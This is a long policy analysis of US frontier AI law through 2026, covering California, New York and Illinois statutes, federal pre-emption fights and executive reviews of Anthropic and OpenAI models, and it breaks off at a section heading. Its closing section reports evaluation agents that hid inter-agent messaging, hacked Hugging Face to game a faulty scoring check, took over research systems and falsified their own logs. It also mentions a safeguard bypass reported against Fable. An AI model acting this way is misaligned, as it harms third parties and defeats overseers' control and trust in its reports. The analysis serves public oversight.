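Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The largest version of Llama 3.1, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well over the European threshold but would have fallen below the bill's 10^26 threshold.

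Before training a model, a developer had to set up protections against its theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

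The developer could not release or use the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would make that judgement itself, without an agency's permission, but the attorney general could challenge the decision and ask a court to block the release. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models, so a competitor's more careful practice could have become evidence against it.

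Developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to identify the customers using it.

A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If the computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages.

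### The veto and its reasons

The assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, and the Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, argued that the bill would harm American innovation.

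In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's design, and some of his objections are stronger than others.

He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The criticism was fair. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum could only have been adjusted for inflation, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

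Newsom also complained, much less convincingly, that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The duties fell on developers, so a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had none. Developers had to look only for critical harms, some of which, such as attacks on power grids, are high-risk by definition. And the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which its customers will use it.

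The bill required yearly updates to the computing threshold and a yearly review of each developer's procedures, which weakens his third concern, that the rules would not keep up with the technology. He had a stronger case in asking for rules based on evidence, because nobody could predict what a court would consider an unreasonable risk.

Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said in a statement from his Senate office that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the governor had made the bill sound more demanding than it was, since it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summary understates the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Leading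 developers had promised something similar in Seoul in May 2024, but each company judged its own compliance, whereas the bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer.

A year later Newsom signed a bill that used the same computing threshold and also took no account of where a model was deployed, so those two objections can't have been decisive. The main difference was that the new law required less of developers.

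### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose an approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

SB 53 also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for that risk and reduces it. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish, in a system card or a separate document, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

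SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. However, a large developer must comply with its own framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a developer commits in its framework to a test for biological weapons risks before every release, skipping the test is illegal. The developer can remove that commitment as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

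Legislators weakened the bill further on its way to the governor. According to the committee's analysis, they:

- removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- made assessments of models used inside the company confidential.

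Anthropic supported the bill, but two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue. The European AI Act allows a fine of up to 3%, or $15 million.

The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which would cover Google's "experimental" launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. But it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company could argue that a public trial is evaluation. The definition also leaves out use by the developer's own staff, but large developers send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of their risk assessments for such use, normally every three months.

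### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. PYMNTS reported that the bill required developers to keep detailed testing records and barred any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

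Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

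New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules. The office could make the duties more specific without a new act, roughly as Collingridge recommended for a young technology. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which Illinois bill became law

Illinois legislators considered at least two bills on frontier AI models. SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have banned large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. That law has no such ban; it largely copies California's rules and adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

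The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules are much more precise than the White House accord of September 2026, which did not define "independent". But the developer still chooses its auditor. The act does not limit when the developer can replace an auditor that is too critical, or specify whether the auditor may take a concern directly to the state. Boeing's history suggests that both omissions matter.

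The audit also checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following its own framework, but not whether a model is safe. A company that followed a weak framework could pass, and it could release several models between audits. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, compared the bill with the safeguards that governments built for cars and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. Under the 1966 car law, however, the government wrote the safety standards, whereas Illinois lets each developer write its own.

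| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Duty before release | Test for critical harm, keep repeatable records, take reasonable care over safeguards | Publish a summary of assessments by the time of release | Same as California | Same as California |
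| Outside check | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | None required; a state office can write rules | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Power to block | Ban on release at unreasonable risk; attorney general could ask a court to enforce it | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations causing harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

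From January 2027, Illinois will also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the ban on operating without one resembles a licensing requirement. A developer that fails to file the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. Newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

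### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three laws with a track record, most of which is confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due only after January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders can see whether a company has published its framework and reports, but not how many incidents it has reported.

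In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber ability, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards at that level against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. As of early December, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

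The incident rules also have a wide gap. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in could fit only the last of these, and whether it did is debatable. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

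California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three laws protect some secrets from publication, and none gives an injured person a new right to sue over a missing or misleading report.

### One standard or fifty

Opponents of state regulation complain that companies will have to follow fifty sets of rules. The Trump administration argues that start-ups in particular will struggle to comply, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The argument has some weight because states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, by the count in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

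*AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that there are several patchworks of state AI laws, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing and labels for AI-generated content. States can copy each other's mistakes as easily as their good ideas. The paper cites a California labelling law that Newsom asked legislators to fix before it took effect. By then, the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

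The states reply that their frontier laws are converging. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators see their law as part of a state-led national standard, and estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Lawyers who advise companies on the laws largely agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork.

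For these three laws, the states have the better argument. A developer can write one framework for all three, publish one report per model, report incidents within 72 hours and hire one auditor. The main duties also don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which include almost every start-up. The complaint is stronger against other state AI laws, which vary much more, and it could apply here too if New York's new office writes rules that the other two states don't share. California and Illinois accept the complaint's logic, since both bar their cities from regulating frontier developers.

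### The attempts at federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senators tried to keep a version by tying it to federal broadband money, and a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

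State legislators continued to work on AI bills in the weeks around the vote. Wiener expanded SB 53, New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, and a Republican legislator in Michigan introduced a frontier AI bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund that state.

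Republican leaders in Congress tried again late in the year, this time by attaching pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but they dropped the idea in early December. President Trump then signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order could work only if the administration won lawsuits or states feared losing money. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

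In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline of a law that would set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and override state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) records that the administration cited New York's RAISE Act among the state laws it considered dangerous. A week after the outline appeared, Hochul signed the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law.

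By July, two members of Congress, one from each party, had published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Virginia had ordered its officials to study a similar scheme. Several later bills in Congress also contain pre-emption clauses, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

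Congress could reduce duplication without displacing the states. California's law allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its whole act if they are as strict and require independent audits. If Congress matched those requirements, a developer could follow the federal rules and satisfy both states. If Congress adopted weaker rules, developers would still have to meet the state requirements unless it also pre-empted them.

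## The US executive branch in 2026: Mythos, GPT-5.6 and review by request

Before Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, federal officials had forced two AI models off the market and individually approved the first customers for a third. No Act of Congress required any of the three to be assessed before release. President Trump had opposed such requirements since his first day back in office, when he rescinded President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government. His officials based their review on a testing centre that had no power to compel anyone, an executive order that expressly did not create a licensing requirement, and export law.

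### The testing centre and its agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in late 2023. The next summer, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out the other frontier developers. In 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but kept its testing work.

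In 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*. CAISI planned to test versions of the models without their safeguards to see how much they could help with hacking and other misuse, but it had no power to stop a release.

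Concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led to the push for the new agreements. Anthropic announced the model, which could find many software vulnerabilities on its own, in April 2026 and judged it too dangerous to release to the public. *OpenAI expands trusted access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that OpenAI then began offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to what its chief executive Sam Altman called "critical cyber defenders". Both companies were choosing who could use their best hacking models before the government asked them to.

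Anthropic's warning prompted the White House to draft an executive order asking developers to submit models for review up to 90 days before public release. Nobody had yet been harmed, so the warning was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Industry representatives argued that the review would slow down their products, and the final version allowed 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

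### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It covers models based only on their ability to attack computer systems, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and decide how well a model must do on them to count as a "covered frontier model". It sets no computing threshold like the ones in California and the EU. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the White House's cyber and science offices and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

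The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. They had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was the part of government with agreements to test these models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This period ends before the planned release to partners, although news reports often describe it as a 30-day review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, 60 days before the public. The partners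 are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the month before public release to find and fix security flaws in their systems.

However, the order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before release would also comply. The order does not require the government to finish its tests or the developer to act on the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that leading developers could decline to take part.

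The order also includes a clause stating that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The clause reassured the industry, but it limits only what officials can do under that section. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

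Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Lutnick that barred any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not feasibly block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

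The government imposed export controls after Amazon reported that it had bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that users were about to unlock the model's dangerous abilities. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by its "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

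Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the government had described the problem only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats them across a wide range of tasks.

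When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, GPT-5.5, its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Half a dozen existing models could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop also found general agreement that the abilities in Amazon's report were not new. Removing access to Fable would have done very little to stop an attacker who could switch to Kimi.

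The officials' case is stronger if it concerns the next jailbreak rather than Amazon's. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Acting only after criminals had used it would be too late, and the officials could not know on June 12 how soon that would happen. But this argument applies equally to every capable model on the market, and Anthropic warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

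On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline because it was meant for the general public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report 99.9% of the time, and CAISI had tested it. Anthropic expected the filter to block more harmless coding requests as well, and security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

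### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

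OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model's strongest version, Sol, to about 20 partners. The government had approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The process was informal. OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

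In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, partners abroad and network defenders. OpenAI had agreed to the process because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a wide release.

Sol fell below "critical," the most dangerous level in OpenAI's safety framework, which is reserved for models that can assemble a complete working exploit by themselves. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but never assembled such an exploit by itself. OpenAI also cautioned that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model. The government may therefore have had good reason to be stricter, but it published no threshold of its own.

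On July 7 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and OpenAI released it two days later.

### The legal authority for each step

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary review | The president's power to direct federal agencies |
| June 12 | Licence requirement for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, in a disputed reading |
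| By June 25 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | None needed, because OpenAI agreed |
| June 26 and 30 | Partial exemption, then removal of the licence requirement | The same export laws |
| July 7 | Go-ahead for GPT-5.6 | None; the end of a voluntary limit |

Lutnick's June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

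The letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in listed countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter denied access to every foreign national, including Canadians. On June 23 a legal technology firm with staff in Canada sued to overturn it.

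It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law unless technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce had none.

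The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy much of the model's ability, then giving access looks more like handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form as an export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Copying a model from its answers is similarly laborious.

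On this evidence, I think Commerce probably exceeded its authority, at least over foreigners in the United States. No court appears to have decided the question. Anthropic had good reason to comply before challenging Commerce, because a wilful breach of export controls is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The 2018 Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, so a plaintiff has to show that the department lacked the power altogether or violated the Constitution.

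The president has no general power to fill such gaps by order. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Executive Order 14409 stays within this limit because it binds only federal agencies. The request to OpenAI also stayed within it if the company was free to refuse.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But officials made the request within two weeks of showing that they could cut off access to a competitor's models overnight, and a company facing that threat might well agree to terms that no court would have let the government impose. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable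 AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the review framework by the order's August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4, officials briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller firms on the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House decided not to publish it and still hadn't five weeks later.

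Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, though one source told her that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A group of officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would run the review.

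Closed models are those whose weights the developer does not publish. Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. This is a large gap because nobody can recall these models after release. Some makers of open models disliked the exclusion because they feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval.

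One reported provision would require the developer to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, record access in detail, and limit its employees' use of the model. California's definition of deployment does not cover such internal use.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who agree on little else. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, argued that the work belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

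The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on the tests and foreign governments could learn which weaknesses the agency knows about. But neither concern justifies hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review takes, or what happens when the government and the developer disagree.

### Did the autumn models need clearance?

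On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged launch, starting with selected organisations on September 3 and reaching paying ChatGPT customers within days. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

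The law didn't require clearance for any of these models. The August framework was voluntary, and Lutnick's June letter had named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies may still have submitted the new models and waited for private approval. Neither company appears to have announced doing so, either for these releases or for the Claude 5.2 models that followed. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the framework is unpublished.

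In June, the government approved GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers one by one, even though the model fell short of OpenAI's critical level. It is odd that Astra, which did reach that level, went on general sale within days without any restriction that the government acknowledged. There may be a sensible explanation, such as the abilities that OpenAI held back or a thorough review in August, but a competitor planning its own launch would have had to guess what it was.

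### The centre's staff and the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, officials planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by *The Information*. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the decision-making.

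In a November follow-up, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job in April within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Its annual budget was $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. It had also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

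Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre was small, lacked a permanent director and had little influence where it was, and its tests are no use if decision-makers never hear about them. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the testers report to them, the officials who decide on a release also oversee the evidence for it and can keep that evidence from the public.

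### What review without a statute gained and lost

The administration's method was fast. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours. Fable 5 returned after 18 days with a new filter that a government body had tested. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public launch in 13 days. By comparison, federal reviews of new drugs and chemicals take months. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, a slower process would have been useless.

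Officials could act that quickly partly because they did not have to set a standard in advance, show Anthropic their evidence in writing or give it a way to appeal, all of which a statute would normally require. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the June controls but thought the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had considered Biden's proposed rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

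Using export law also made the remedy fit the risk poorly. It let Commerce distinguish between users by nationality, although an American criminal with a working jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one. A law written for the purpose could have required Anthropic to fix the weakness within a set time, or to switch off only the affected abilities, while other customers kept using the model.

Because officials published no reasons for their decisions, it was hard to tell whether they were treating companies equally. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out in June. The government treated OpenAI quite differently two weeks later, which did not ease that suspicion. It may have had a sound technical reason for the difference, but it would have had to publish its tests to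 prove it.

On the night it took its models offline, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could keep much of the speed of the government's action in June by allowing an emergency suspension that lapses after a few weeks unless officials publish their evidence and defend it before a judge. Similarly, under the 1962 drug law, a government that uses its emergency power to suspend a drug's approval must then give the maker a prompt hearing.

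## The July 2026 agent intrusion and the bills in Congress

In the week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, hundreds of AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a rule requiring assessment before release would not have covered it. By early December, members of Congress had published bills to license models, put government testers inside AI companies and let officials halt a model in an emergency, but none had become law.

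### What the investigators found

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

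A fault in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scoring didn't include.

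OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI had given the models weaker safeguards for these tests than its public products have. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and separately gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

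METR's account is good evidence, but its investigators worked under tight limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified, on a small scale, part of its own record. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running AI models. The investigators acknowledge that, in some drafting decisions, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

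### A harm that came before release

A duty that begins at release would have had no effect on the research model and little on GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch on July 7, but that clearance did not determine how OpenAI could run the model in its own tests.

The incident is awkward for supporters of required testing because a test led to the harm. Evaluators weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the model can do the most damage while those safeguards are weakened. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities, without rules on containing those tests, would create more opportunities for this kind of accident.

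The warning signs appeared long before any release would have triggered a review. OpenAI dates the first unapproved message between agents to May 12. In late May, one of its teams noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the messages were, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. A duty to report such findings outside the company might have stopped the tests in time.

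A legislature therefore has to decide when the duty starts. It could choose the start of training, the first test in which a model can act on other computers, or the first use by the company's staff. The second option fits the July case best, since the research model did its damage before anyone used it for work. A rule about "internal deployment" might not cover that case, because OpenAI could argue that an evaluation is not deployment.

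### The response, July to November

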